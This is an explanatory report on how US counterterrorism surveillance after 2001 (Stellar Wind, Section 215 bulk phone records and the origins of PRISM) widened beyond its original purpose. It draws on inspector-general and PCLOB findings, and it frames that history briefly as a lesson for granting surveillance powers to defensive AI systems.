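# How United States counterterrorism surveillance grew beyond its original purpose after 2001, and what that implies for defensive AI

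## What was the surveillance meant to do when it began in 2001?

On 11 September 2001, hijackers from the militant group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Three weeks later, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, to collect phone calls, emails and the records of both inside the United States without a court order. The collection was meant to help the agency look for the next attack. The authorisation ran for thirty days, but Bush kept renewing it for more than five years. Between 2004 and 2008, judges and then Congress gave each part of the surveillance a new legal basis. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that revealed how much the agency was by then collecting.

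A defensive AI is an AI system given access to communications, networks or records so that it can detect attacks, dangerous people or rogue AI systems. Its powers would resemble the NSA's, and one argument against granting them is that they would widen as the NSA's did. This section describes the aims and limits of the surveillance in 2001, as a starting point for measuring how much it widened.

### The law before the attacks

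Bush's authorisation bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which Congress wrote after a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed NSA and FBI operations that no judge had reviewed. The committee found in 1975 and 1976 that the NSA had for thirty years obtained copies of international telegrams from the main American cable companies. The agency had also kept a watch list of Americans whose messages it picked out, which began in the early 1960s with people travelling to Cuba and by the end of the decade included opponents of the Vietnam War and civil rights leaders. The FBI had wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. and run covert campaigns to disrupt political groups.

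Congress required a judge's approval for such surveillance rather than banning it. Before wiretapping anyone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government must now get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court). The court's federal judges, seven at first and eleven since 2001, review requests in secret and normally hear only the government's side. Officials must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a foreign terrorist group, and that the target uses the phone line or account in question. Unlike police seeking an ordinary search warrant, they do not have to show that they will probably find evidence of a crime. They must also follow minimization procedures, which are rules on keeping, using and sharing information about US persons.

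The rules are stricter when the government collects the content of a communication than when it collects metadata. Content is the words, images or files in the communication. Metadata is data about it, such as the numbers, time and length of a call. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that callers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. The government also has to show a court much less to get approval for a device that records only numbers (a pen register for outgoing calls, a trap-and-trace device for incoming ones) than for a wiretap.

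The rules also depend on who the people are and where the collection happens. A US person is, broadly, a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a US company or association. The NSA collects foreigners' communications overseas under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order, without a judge's involvement. Inside the United States, the NSA generally needed a court order to collect from a wire unless the communication both began and ended abroad, according to a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009).

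By 2001, much of the world's internet traffic passed through the United States, and the NSA needed a court order to read a foreigner's webmail from an American server even if the foreigner was in Pakistan. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), in a draft history that leaked in 2013, put the average wait between a FISA request and the first data at four to six weeks. The emergency procedure took a day to a day and a half, which the agency still thought too long.

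Congress publicly loosened FISA in the Patriot Act of October 2001. Until then, an official applying for surveillance had to certify that "the purpose" was to obtain foreign intelligence. Courts had read this as the primary purpose, and the Justice Department had built internal barriers between its intelligence investigators and its prosecutors to avoid accusations that it used FISA to gather evidence for trials. The Act changed the wording to "a significant purpose", which allowed investigators to use FISA even when their main aim was prosecution, provided foreign intelligence was also a significant aim. Supporters argued that the barriers had kept agents from sharing what they knew before the attacks. Critics answered that prosecutors could now avoid the stricter test for a criminal wiretap. A special appeals court upheld the change in 2002.

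### The authorisation of 4 October 2001

Most public knowledge of Bush's secret programme comes from the government's inspectors general, whom Congress ordered to investigate in 2008. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) was a summary. The New York Times sued for the full text and obtained a redacted version in April 2015 and a fuller one later, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Further-Declassified Version*. The investigators interviewed about 200 people, but several central figures declined or did not reply, including the attorney general, the vice president's counsel and the lawyer who wrote the first legal opinions. The account of the early weeks therefore relies heavily on Michael Hayden, then director of the NSA.

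By Hayden's account, Vice President Dick Cheney asked through George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, whether the NSA could do more. Hayden replied that he could do nothing more within his existing authority, and Tenet asked what he could do with additional authority. Hayden consulted his staff on what would be operationally useful and technically feasible, and his answer became the basis of the programme. Nobody documented the discussions. The design thus began from what the agency could do, at a time when officials expected another attack and felt pressure to act quickly.

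Justice Department lawyers had already rejected one of the techniques in 1999. Officials feared attacks around the millennium, and the NSA proposed to trace contacts through American phone numbers, masking the numbers even from its own analysts. The lawyers told the agency that December that this was electronic surveillance under FISA and could not go ahead. Amending the law publicly was also an option. Soon after the 2001 attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president order surveillance without a court. The agency's general counsel asked the White House on 20 September 2001 whether the idea had merit, and the auditors found no record of a reply. The NSA Office of the Inspector General heard anecdotally that officials feared a public debate would expose intelligence methods.

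David Addington, Cheney's counsel, drafted the authorisation, and Bush signed it on 4 October. Its title confined it to "a Limited Period" and to detecting and preventing "Acts of Terrorism within the United States". The programme, known inside the government by the cover name Stellar Wind, covered the content and metadata of both phone calls and internet communications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) counts three "baskets" instead of four because it combines phone and internet content.

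To collect the content of a communication, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or was engaged in or preparing for international terrorism. Its own staff decided whether the evidence met that standard. The test for metadata was far looser, requiring only that one party be outside the United States or that the agency know of no US citizen among the parties.

Hayden told the staff he recruited that the authorisation was temporary and meant to give early warning of attacks in the United States. He promised to go "not one electron or photon more" than it allowed. Its first text could be read as permitting the NSA to intercept calls in which both people were inside the country, though Hayden said he did not realise this until Addington raised it. He told Addington that the NSA would not collect such calls, because it was a foreign intelligence agency and because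 any case strong enough to meet his standard could go to the FISA court.

The NSA collected content and metadata differently. For content, analysts supplied selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, and equipment on the companies' networks picked out the matching communications. Over the life of the programme the NSA targeted about 37,700 selectors, 8 per cent of them for targets in the United States. The agency collected metadata in bulk and searched it afterwards. An analyst entered a suspect's number, and software mapped the numbers in contact with it, typically out to two hops, meaning the suspect's contacts and then their contacts. The NSA sent results that seemed to point to terrorism to the FBI and CIA as leads. It estimated in 2006 that its analysts would see about one in every four million phone records in the database. This limited the intrusion,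 but the agency still had to hold far more records than its analysts would ever see.

### Renewal and secrecy

The programme had to be renewed regularly to continue. Each authorisation lasted roughly 30 to 60 days, and Bush signed 43 of them between October 2001 and December 2006. For every renewal, intelligence analysts wrote a memorandum on the current terrorist threat, and Justice Department lawyers considered whether the threat was grave enough to make warrantless searches reasonable under the Constitution.

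A Justice Department official told the auditors that the intervals between renewals were short mainly so that the programme's value could be reviewed often. The memoranda were badly suited to such reviews because, according to the Offices of the Inspectors General, they did not routinely assess whether Stellar Wind had helped against the threats described in earlier memoranda. The CIA analysts who wrote the first ones did not know what the documents were for. Tenet's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, that recommended surveillance. If a draft seemed too weak to justify renewal, a CIA lawyer asked for more threat information. Analysts in a later office nicknamed the documents the "scary memos", and no director ever refused to sign one.

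None of this means that the threat was invented. The inspector general for the intelligence director's office found the later drafting process reasonable, and analysts described the evidence about al-Qaeda as overwhelming. But a renewal that turns on whether a danger persists will nearly always succeed while the danger persists, whether or not the surveillance does any good. (The auditors' findings on that, which were lukewarm, belong to the question of effectiveness.)

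Knowledge of the programme spread faster among the people who ran it than among those who might have objected. Attorney General John Ashcroft learned of it on the day he certified its legality. Hayden briefed four members of Congress on 25 October 2001. The FISA court's presiding judge was told in January 2002, and the other judges four years later. The NSA's own inspector general had no access until August 2002. By January 2007 the government had cleared 3,033 people, including 1,936 at the NSA, 927 at the CIA and FBI, 64 at the Justice Department, 60 in Congress and 14 at the FISA court.

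### The Justice Department dispute of March 2004

For its first year and a half, the programme rested on the legal opinions of one lawyer, John Yoo. He worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, and the White House allowed no one else there to know about the programme. His first opinion on it was dated 2 November 2001, four weeks after collection began. FISA is, by its terms, the only lawful means of wiretapping for foreign intelligence in the United States. Yoo argued that reading it that way would infringe the president's constitutional powers, and that the statute therefore offered a "safe harbor" without restricting him.

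Yoo's successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious gaps in his opinions. Yoo did not mention a section of FISA that allows warrantless wiretaps for fifteen days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit for it. He also did not discuss *Youngstown* (1952), the leading Supreme Court case on a wartime president's powers. His opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, so they could not justify those activities even if his theory was right.

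The two men tried a narrower argument, that when Congress authorised military force against those responsible for the attacks, it implicitly authorised intercepting their communications, as armies have always done. They concluded that this could support the collection of content, and they also found a legal basis for collecting phone metadata. They could find none for the internet metadata, which the NSA was taking in bulk from data links. Lawfare, a website on national security law, likewise concluded from the journalist Barton Gellman's reporting that the crisis concerned email metadata and not phone metadata. Part of the difficulty was that Bush's own authorisation covered only certain communications. The NSA answered that it did not "acquire" a communication until somebody selected it from the bulk data, so holding that data broke no rule.

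Ashcroft agreed on 4 March 2004 that there were legal problems, and was hospitalized the same day with acute pancreatitis. His deputy, James Comey, took over his powers and refused to certify the renewal due on 11 March. Cheney warned Comey that he was risking thousands of lives. On the evening of 10 March, Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and Andrew Card, the chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's bed in intensive care. By Comey's account, Ashcroft stated his objections forcefully, then said that he was not the attorney general and pointed to Comey. Bush signed the renewal the next morning anyway, and Gonzales certified it, with a new, explicit claim that the president's powers displaced FISA.

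Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Comey and Mueller each met Bush alone on 12 March, and a week later he withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk. The NSA stopped on 26 March. Officials inside the executive branch had forced a president to halt part of a secret programme, which is the clearest success of restraint in these years. Justice Department and NSA lawyers at once began looking for another legal basis. On 14 July, less than sixteen weeks after the collection stopped, the FISA court's presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved it under the provision for pen registers. Her order named the data links and limited who could see the data, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General judged that it otherwise gave the agency essentially the same authority as before.

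### From presidential order to statute

The rest of the programme followed over the next four years.

| Part of the programme | First court order | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata in bulk | 14 July 2004 | Ended in 2011 |
| Phone metadata in bulk | 24 May 2006, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act | Continued until 2015 |
| Content, targets abroad | 10 January 2007 | Protect America Act, August 2007; FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 |
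| Content, targets in the United States | 10 January 2007 | One selector left by January 2009 |

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft* quotes a government spokesman as saying that the internet programme closed for "operational and resource reasons". After The New York Times exposed the interception of calls in December 2005, a company supplying phone records preferred to be legally compelled to provide them, so their collection moved under the court's authority.

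Content collection was the hardest part to fit into FISA, because the NSA wanted to add and drop thousands of foreign targets at will. The Justice Department proposed that the word "facility", which had meant a particular phone number or email address, should mean the gateway or cable that carried foreign targets' messages. NSA officials would then choose the individual numbers and addresses. One FISA judge accepted this in January 2007 for targets abroad. In April a second judge, Roger Vinson, refused to renew the order, holding that Congress had given decisions on probable cause to the court and that only Congress could change that. Collection fell from about 11,000 foreign phone numbers and email addresses to 3,000.

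The administration then went to Congress, which passed a temporary law in August 2007 and a lasting one in July 2008 (the source of today's Section 702). Both allowed the NSA to collect, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, provided that obtaining foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the collection. The collection no longer had to be connected to terrorism. The Offices of the Inspectors General noted that the 2008 law gave the government broader power over international communications than Bush's authorisations had given for the interceptions he acknowledged in 2005.

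### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting expansion of what a surveillance system collects, what it is used for, who may use it, or how long it runs, beyond its approved purpose. Stellar Wind shows why these four dimensions should be considered separately. The clearest expansion was in how long it ran. It was first approved for thirty days but ran under presidential orders for five years, after which permanent arrangements replaced the orders. The number of people with access grew from about 90 at the NSA in the first week to more than 3,000, although the later figure includes people who had since left.

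The programme's purpose changed less steadily. Around the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Bush let the NSA use the programme against Iraq's intelligence service, based on Tenet's finding that the service was engaged in terrorism. The NSA stopped a year later. The expansion from terrorism to foreign intelligence in general, in 2007 and 2008, did last. Collection both expanded and contracted. The authorisation no longer covered Afghanistan from January 2002, after the Taliban fell, and bulk collection of internet data stopped for a few months in 2004.

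Congress voted openly for some of the changes, while others came from secret legal interpretation. The Patriot Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, and the FISA Amendments Act passed it by 69 to 28 after months of public argument, though most members had seen little of the secret record. In the secret interpretations, officials gave the words of a law or order a broader meaning without changing the text, so a citizen who read the statute could not have known. Examples include Yoo's reading of FISA, the NSA's reading of "acquire" and the Justice Department's reading of "facility."

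A breach is different again, because the agency exceeds limits it accepts as binding. In the programme's early days, NSA staff twice violated the authorisation, mainly because the White House had not let them read it. After Kollar-Kotelly's order of July 2004, the agency collected internet data she had not approved. The FISA court found that the agency had "violated its own proposed limitations" but still renewed its permission. Voters can punish an open widening and inspectors can catch a breach, but only people with access to a secret interpretation can contest it, and in 2001 almost nobody outside the agencies and the White House had that access.

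## How did a law on business records come to cover nearly every phone call?

Congress wrote Section 215 of the Patriot Act to let FBI agents obtain business records in terrorism and espionage investigations. In May 2006 the FISA court secretly accepted an interpretation of the word "relevant" in that section that let the NSA collect the records of nearly every phone call in the United States. The public learned of the interpretation seven years later, from Snowden's documents.

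The fullest account of the programme comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board examined classified court papers, and a majority of its members concluded that the programme had no proper basis in the law (PCLOB, 2014).

### The text of Section 215

Congress first let the FBI obtain business records through the FISA court in 1998. The power covered only hotels, storage facilities, vehicle rental firms, and common carriers such as airlines. The FBI also had to offer specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent.

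Section 215 removed both limits in 2001. The FBI could now ask any business or organisation for "any tangible things", and had only to state that it wanted them for an authorised investigation. Recipients could not tell anyone about the order. The provision's breadth and secrecy requirement made it one of the most disputed in the Patriot Act. Congress had set it to expire on a fixed date unless renewed.

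When Congress renewed the provision in March 2006, it added a test to restrain the FBI. Each application now had to state facts that gave reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is a preliminary inquiry that FBI agents may open without particular facts to justify it. The FBI could ask only for things that a grand jury or a court could demand, and it could not investigate a US person solely for speech, worship or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

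While Congress debated these limits, government lawyers were secretly working out how to bring the NSA's collection of phone records under the same provision. The collection still rested on President Bush's authority alone, and reporters at USA Today were investigating it. Nobody mentioned the plan in the public debate, so Congress added the word "relevant" to the statute as a safeguard. Two months later, the government used that word to justify collecting phone records in bulk.

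### The argument of May 2006

Almost none of the records had anything to do with terrorism, and the government's lawyers admitted this in their memorandum to the court. They reasoned that terrorists use telephones, so their calls must be among the billions that Americans make. Investigators cannot know in advance which calls those are. They can find them by tracing contacts from a suspect's number, but only if somebody has kept records of all the calls that might link the suspect to others. The lawyers wrote that the whole collection was therefore relevant "because the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection".

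The lawyers relied heavily on Judge Kollar-Kotelly's 2004 order, which had allowed bulk collection of internet metadata on similar reasoning. That order covered selected data links that were relatively likely to carry messages of counterterrorism interest, whereas the phone request covered all of a company's calls. The lawyers did not discuss this difference. They did explain why analysts wanted to follow phone contacts for three hops when they could follow internet contacts for only two. Email is full of spam, they said, while telephone users do not normally contact huge numbers of people at once.

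PCLOB found three more gaps in the memorandum. Section 215 provides for records to go to the FBI, but these would go to the NSA. The government wanted the companies to hand over records that did not yet exist, every day for ninety days, and its lawyers cited nothing in the provision that allowed this. The lawyers also did not mention the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which forbids phone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order is not one of them. The government did not raise that problem with the court until late 2008.

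The memorandum is dated 23 May 2006, and Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. The ten-page order is mostly rules for handling the records, and Howard wrote no opinion explaining why the law allowed the NSA to have them. No FISA judge wrote such an explanation until August 2013. By then fourteen judges had approved the programme in an initial order and thirty-four renewals, according to *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), a legal defence the Obama administration issued two months after the leak.

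The order expanded what the statute permitted, while the NSA went on receiving the same records without a break. In 1998 an FBI agent needed facts about a person to obtain that person's records, but after May 2006 the NSA could obtain the records of people it knew nothing about.

### From the phone company to the analyst

About every ninety days, FBI officials asked the FISA court to renew the programme. A judge issued a main order with the rules for the NSA and a separate order to each phone company. Each company sent the NSA its new records every day. A record showed the two phone numbers, the date, time and length of the call, and technical details such as the call's route or the handset's identity. It did not contain names, addresses or anything the callers said. The companies removed data showing which mast a mobile phone had used, although an area code could still indicate roughly where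 a landline was.

Most of the records were of calls between two people inside the United States. The NSA did not receive records of every call. At least one company supplied only part of its records, and according to Marcy Wheeler's national security blog, emptywheel, AT&T's mobile phone records entered the programme only in August 2011. The legal theory covered every call from the start, and the database came closer to including them all over time.

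NSA technicians put the records into a common format and could remove unwanted data, including numbers with very high call volumes. Software restricted access to staff trained in the court's rules. The NSA had to delete each record within five years, unless an analyst's search had returned it.

Before an analyst could search the records, one of twenty-two designated officials had to approve the "seed", usually a phone number, from which the search would start. Howard's original order allowed seven such officials. The official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's order. This standard requires specific facts but is easier to meet than the probable cause needed for a wiretap. For example, if intelligence reports showed that a man had emailed a known suspect to further a plot, and another report gave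 his phone number, the number would qualify.

The judges never defined "associated with", so the NSA wrote its own criteria. It could not approve an American's number solely because of activity protected by the First Amendment, but it could count attendance at a rally or a place of worship alongside other evidence. Approval lasted a year, or six months if a US person seemed to be using the number. NSA officials made these decisions without a judge, except during a period in 2009 when the court took over approvals after learning that the agency had broken its rules.

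Once an official had approved the seed, the analyst could trace its contacts out to three hops and see the date, time and length of every call between them. The software blocked a fourth hop. The NSA said it always started from a specific seed and never searched the bulk records for suspicious patterns. Electrospaces (2016), a website on signals intelligence, found no indication otherwise.

Search results were subject to looser rules. An analyst could keep them beyond five years, search them with numbers that nobody had approved, and combine them with data from other programmes. At first these rules applied to the results of searches that analysts ran themselves. In late 2012 the FISA court approved an automated system that periodically searched on every approved seed, out to three hops, and put all the results in a repository called the "corporate store".

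Analysts could search the corporate store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting anyone of terrorism. They could also apply the pattern analysis that the NSA said it did not use on the bulk records. The court's orders required the agency to log searches of the main database but not searches of the results in the corporate store, although other NSA rules may have required this. The suspicion test therefore stopped protecting a person's records once they fell within three hops of a number that analysts had searched.

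In the last step, the NSA sent a report to the FBI or another agency. Before the NSA could share information about a US person, a senior official had to find that the information related to counterterrorism and was necessary to understand the intelligence. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA issued 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. PCLOB judged that the programme had limited value.

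### How many people three hops could reach

PCLOB illustrated the reach of a search by assuming that each phone number has 75 contacts and that no two numbers share any. The first hop yields 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 and the third 75 × 75 × 75. The administration reported that the NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, so the last column shows the totals multiplied by 300.

| Hops from the seed | New numbers at this hop | Total numbers reached | Total for 300 seeds |
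|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 75 | 75 | 22,500 |
| Two | 5,625 | 5,700 | 1.7 million |
| Three | 421,875 | 427,575 | 128 million |

Using a similar calculation, PCLOB estimated that the corporate store would contain records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. Officials had stressed in August 2013 that the searches involved only a tiny fraction of the records in the database and that no person ever saw most of the rest. The estimate and the officials' account can both be true, because searches that start from a few hundred seeds can reach a large number of phone numbers by the third hop.

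In January 2014 President Barack Obama reduced the limit to two hops, which PCLOB also recommended that month. On these assumptions the change removed almost 99 per cent of the numbers a search could reach.

The real figures depend on how people's contacts overlap. Friends and relatives tend to call the same people, so a search reaches fewer different numbers than the multiplication implies. But some numbers have millions of contacts, and one such number can connect strangers across the country. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler (2013), in *MetaPhone*, measured this second effect using call records that volunteers supplied through a phone app.

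Only one pair of Mayer and Mutchler's participants had ever called each other. Even so, calls to other numbers linked more than 90 per cent of participants into a single network. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone connected 17.5 per cent of them, and T-Mobile then had over 45 million American subscribers. Delivery firms, automated sales calls and Skype's shared outgoing numbers had the same effect. When Mayer and Mutchler simulated a three-hop search, it usually took in most of the participants' numbers. They acknowledged that their volunteers were not representative of the country and that they knew nothing about the phone numbers from which the NSA actually started its searches.

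The NSA could reduce this effect by removing the busiest numbers before a search. Mayer and Mutchler read the FISA court's opinions as allowing this but not requiring it. The agency may therefore have searched much less widely than the legal limit allowed.

With a larger sample, the same researchers and John Mitchell later estimated that one seed would give access to the records of about 25,000 people under the two-hop rule, more than four times the figure in the simple calculation. They concluded that the earlier three-hop rule had given analysts legal authority to see the records of most of the US population, so Obama's cut to two hops was still a large reduction. Mutchler told the magazine Inverse that hop limits are "mostly useless" unless somebody first removes the busiest numbers.

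### What phone records reveal

Defenders of the programme stressed that the NSA was collecting "just metadata". *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), by Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell of Stanford University, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, tested how much such data can reveal. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that copied the numbers, times and lengths of their past calls and texts. The app collected records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The researchers then identified as many of the numbers as they could, using inexpensive automated searches and searching by hand.

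The researchers inferred that one participant had an irregular heartbeat from calls to a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a heart monitor hotline. Another participant had often called a gun dealer specialising in AR rifles and the customer service line of a company that makes them, so probably owned one. The researchers had about six months of the participants' records, while the NSA could keep records for five years.

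*MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2014), an earlier stage of the work, shows how common such calls are. Its 546 participants had been in contact with 33,688 different numbers. Mayer and Mutchler could identify only 18 per cent of the numbers from two public directories, but still found that 57 per cent of participants had called a health service, 10 per cent a lawyer or legal service and 8 per cent a religious organisation. One woman had a long early-morning call with her sister, rang a local Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks.

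Mayer and Mutchler checked some of their guesses. They assumed that people belong to the religion they call most, and were right about 11 of the 15 participants who had called a religious organisation and given a religious status on Facebook. They used public information to confirm the heart condition and the rifle, and chose not to ask participants about three other sensitive patterns, including the calls to the clinic.

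Leaving names out of the records did little to protect callers. In Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), another report from the project, the researchers used three free directories to match 27 per cent of 5,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to a person or business. When they added web searches and a commercial database, they identified 91 numbers in a sample of 100. The FBI could also subpoena a phone company for a customer's name.

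The study's participants were volunteers with Android phones, and the most striking inferences come from a handful of them. Fifteen people is a small sample for judging accuracy. But a government database would generally support stronger inferences than the study's data, because it held more years of calls and covered the people at the other end. The research shows that the records are sensitive, but not that NSA analysts looked for illnesses or religious beliefs, and the court's rules gave them no authority to search the bulk records for that.

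### The case for the programme

The constitutional defence rested on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court ruling. Police had asked a phone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect called from his home. The court reasoned that he had voluntarily given those numbers to the company and accepted the risk that it would pass them on.

Judge Claire Eagan applied that rule to the whole country in August 2013, in the first FISA court opinion to explain the legal basis of the phone programme. She reasoned that if one caller has no protected interest in the numbers, collecting them from millions of callers does not create one. She also accepted the 2006 argument that the statute allowed bulk collection because the records included those of terrorists' calls, which analysts could find only by searching the full set. In her view, this was enough to meet what she called a "low statutory hurdle".

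Judge William Pauley reached the same result in a New York federal court on 27 December 2013. Unlike the FISA judges, he had heard from an opponent of the programme, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had sued in *ACLU v. Clapper*. He held that *Smith* settled the constitutional question and that the records were relevant because a complete collection made the NSA's searches comprehensive.

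The administration also drew on ordinary litigation, where courts often let a party obtain a large set of documents to find a few useful ones, and lawyers call the whole set "relevant". It argued that Congress presumably knew this when it chose the word. Officials denied that their theory would let them collect everything. They argued that phone records are unusual because their value lies in the connections between them, unlike medical or library records. They also argued that Congress had endorsed the programme by extending Section 215 unchanged after the government made information about the programme available to all members.

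### The case against it

PCLOB's majority thought the relevance theory was circular. If records become relevant because the government has a tool that needs all of them, then the only limit on collection is how much the government's computers can search. Terrorists also send emails, open bank accounts, rent cars and book hotel rooms, so the theory could cover those records too. The administration's point about connections narrows the theory less than it appears to, because bank transfers and emails connect people just as calls do, and the NSA had already collected internet metadata in bulk on the same reasoning.

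The comparison with litigation also fails. In each case the government cited, something about the dispute explained why the party wanted those particular documents. Investigators who suspect a doctor of fraud may demand many of that doctor's files, but they have never been able to demand every doctor's files on the ground that some doctors commit fraud. One case involved a company's entire life expectancy database, but the parties in that case were arguing about how the company estimated life expectancy.

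Congress had also required records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation". The government listed several terrorist organisations in each application and declared the same records relevant to every investigation of those groups. PCLOB saw little practical difference between this and claiming that the records were relevant to counterterrorism in general. Congress had excluded threat assessments to keep the FBI from gathering records before it had any facts to investigate, and the government's approach would defeat that exclusion.

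The majority rejected the claim that Congress had approved the theory by renewing the law. Legislators may adopt a settled interpretation when they re-enact a statute, but re-enactment cannot override the statute's plain meaning, and voters could not hold anyone responsible for an interpretation they were not allowed to see. The board's chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the board had found no bad faith by officials (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to end the programme.

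A separate argument challenged *Smith* itself. On 16 December 2013, eleven days before Pauley's decision, Judge Richard Leon ruled in *Klayman v. Obama* that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The police in *Smith* had briefly recorded the numbers one suspect dialled, whereas the NSA was keeping five years of call records on people it did not suspect. Americans also used their phones for far more of their lives than in 1979. Leon thought such records reflect "a wealth of detail" about a person's family, politics, work, religion and sexual relationships. The Stanford findings support him on what the records reveal, but they cannot settle how the law should treat them.

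Leon suspended his order while the government appealed. In August 2015 an appeals court set the order aside because the plaintiffs had not adequately shown that the NSA had collected their own records. The court therefore did not decide whether Leon was right about the Constitution.

The statutory argument succeeded on appeal. On 7 May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, overturned Pauley's decision in *ACLU v. Clapper*. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that Congress had not authorised the programme, because the government's interpretation of "relevant" had no real connection to any particular investigation. He added that Congress could not have approved that interpretation by its silence, because the government had kept it from the public. The court decided the case on the statute and left the constitutional question open. The next month, Congress replaced bulk collection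 with narrower requests to the phone companies (Landau and Lubin, 2020), and the NSA's analysts lost access to the old records that November.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on the programme in *United States v. Moalin* on 2 September 2020. A man convicted of sending money to a Somali militant group had challenged the programme's use in his case. The judges upheld his conviction but held that the collection had violated FISA and suggested that it may also have been unconstitutional, according to Electrospaces' *About the legality and constitutionality of the Section 215 metadata program* (2020).

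By August 2013, fourteen FISA judges had approved the programme, more than the number of judges who had criticised it, but they had heard only from the government, and most gave no reasons for accepting its theory. Both appeals courts that heard opposing arguments and decided the statutory question found the collection unlawful. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it, so the constitutional argument remains less settled than the statutory one.

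### Did the purpose widen as well?

The rules for searching the main database stayed close to the original 2001 purpose. Officials stated in 2013 that the bulk records could lawfully be searched only for counterterrorism, and every search had to start from a phone number, called a seed, linked to a terrorist organisation that the court had approved for such searches.

Iran is the hardest case for that description. The New York Times reported in August 2015 that the NSA had used the phone records to look for Iranian agents and "associated terrorist organizations". The newspaper based this on an August 2010 letter from the Justice Department to John Bates, then the FISA court's presiding judge, according to Sputnik's *NSA Snoops Used Wiretapping Program to Hunt Iranian Spies, Terrorists* (2015), a summary by the Russian state news agency. Wheeler had already noticed in emptywheel's *Iran Is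 a Terrorist Organization* that Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, seemed to include Iran when she described the programme in June 2013.

The letter shows that the searches extended to Iran by 2010, but it does not give the date when searches for Iranian agents began. The United States has classed Iran as a state sponsor of terrorism since 1984, so the government could treat Iranian agents as a terrorist target. Still, searching for a foreign state's agents is closer to ordinary espionage work than searching for al-Qaeda members, which is what the judges had in mind when they first approved the programme.

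The rules were looser still for the corporate store, which analysts could search for any valid foreign intelligence purpose. From late 2012, a call record could enter the store because of a terrorism suspect three hops away and then be used in an inquiry unrelated to terrorism. But any lead about a US person that the NSA passed to other agencies still had to concern counterterrorism.

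## How did PRISM work, and how did its purposes widen?

Under PRISM, the NSA picks a foreigner abroad, and an American internet company then hands over what that person sends and receives, including the content. By contrast, the NSA's phone records program first collected records on nearly everyone in the United States and then searched them for suspects. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, authorizes PRISM. In mid-2011, PRISM supplied 91 per cent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702. Snowden's documents made PRISM public in June 2013.

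The most detailed official description is PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). The board published it five months after its report on the phone records, and judged Section 702 much more favourably.

### The laws of 2007 and 2008

In early 2007 the NSA had two ways to obtain foreigners' messages from American companies. One was the court-supervised successor to Stellar Wind's content collection. The other was the ordinary FISA order, which the government sought one person at a time for suspected terrorists abroad who used American email services. Each application had to meet the usual probable cause test, even if the person wrote mostly to other people overseas. Officials told Congress that the applications took "considerable resources" and sometimes prevented them from collecting intelligence.

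Congress responded with the Protect America Act of August 2007, which was due to expire after 180 days. It let the attorney general authorise up to a year of surveillance of people believed to be abroad, without individual court orders. The act set no condition on the target's nationality. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, had to determine that they had reasonable procedures for checking that targets were abroad. The FISA court reviewed the procedures, but had to approve them unless the government's judgement was "clearly erroneous", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

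The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced the temporary law with Section 702, which was stricter in several ways. The government could no longer target US persons anywhere under Section 702, and it needed an individual court order to collect the communications of an American abroad. It also could not target anyone known to be in the United States, or acquire a message when it knew the sender and all recipients were there. It could not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States, a practice known as reverse targeting. The FISA court now also had to review the minimization procedures, decide whether the whole arrangement complied with the Fourth Amendment, and explain its decision in writing.

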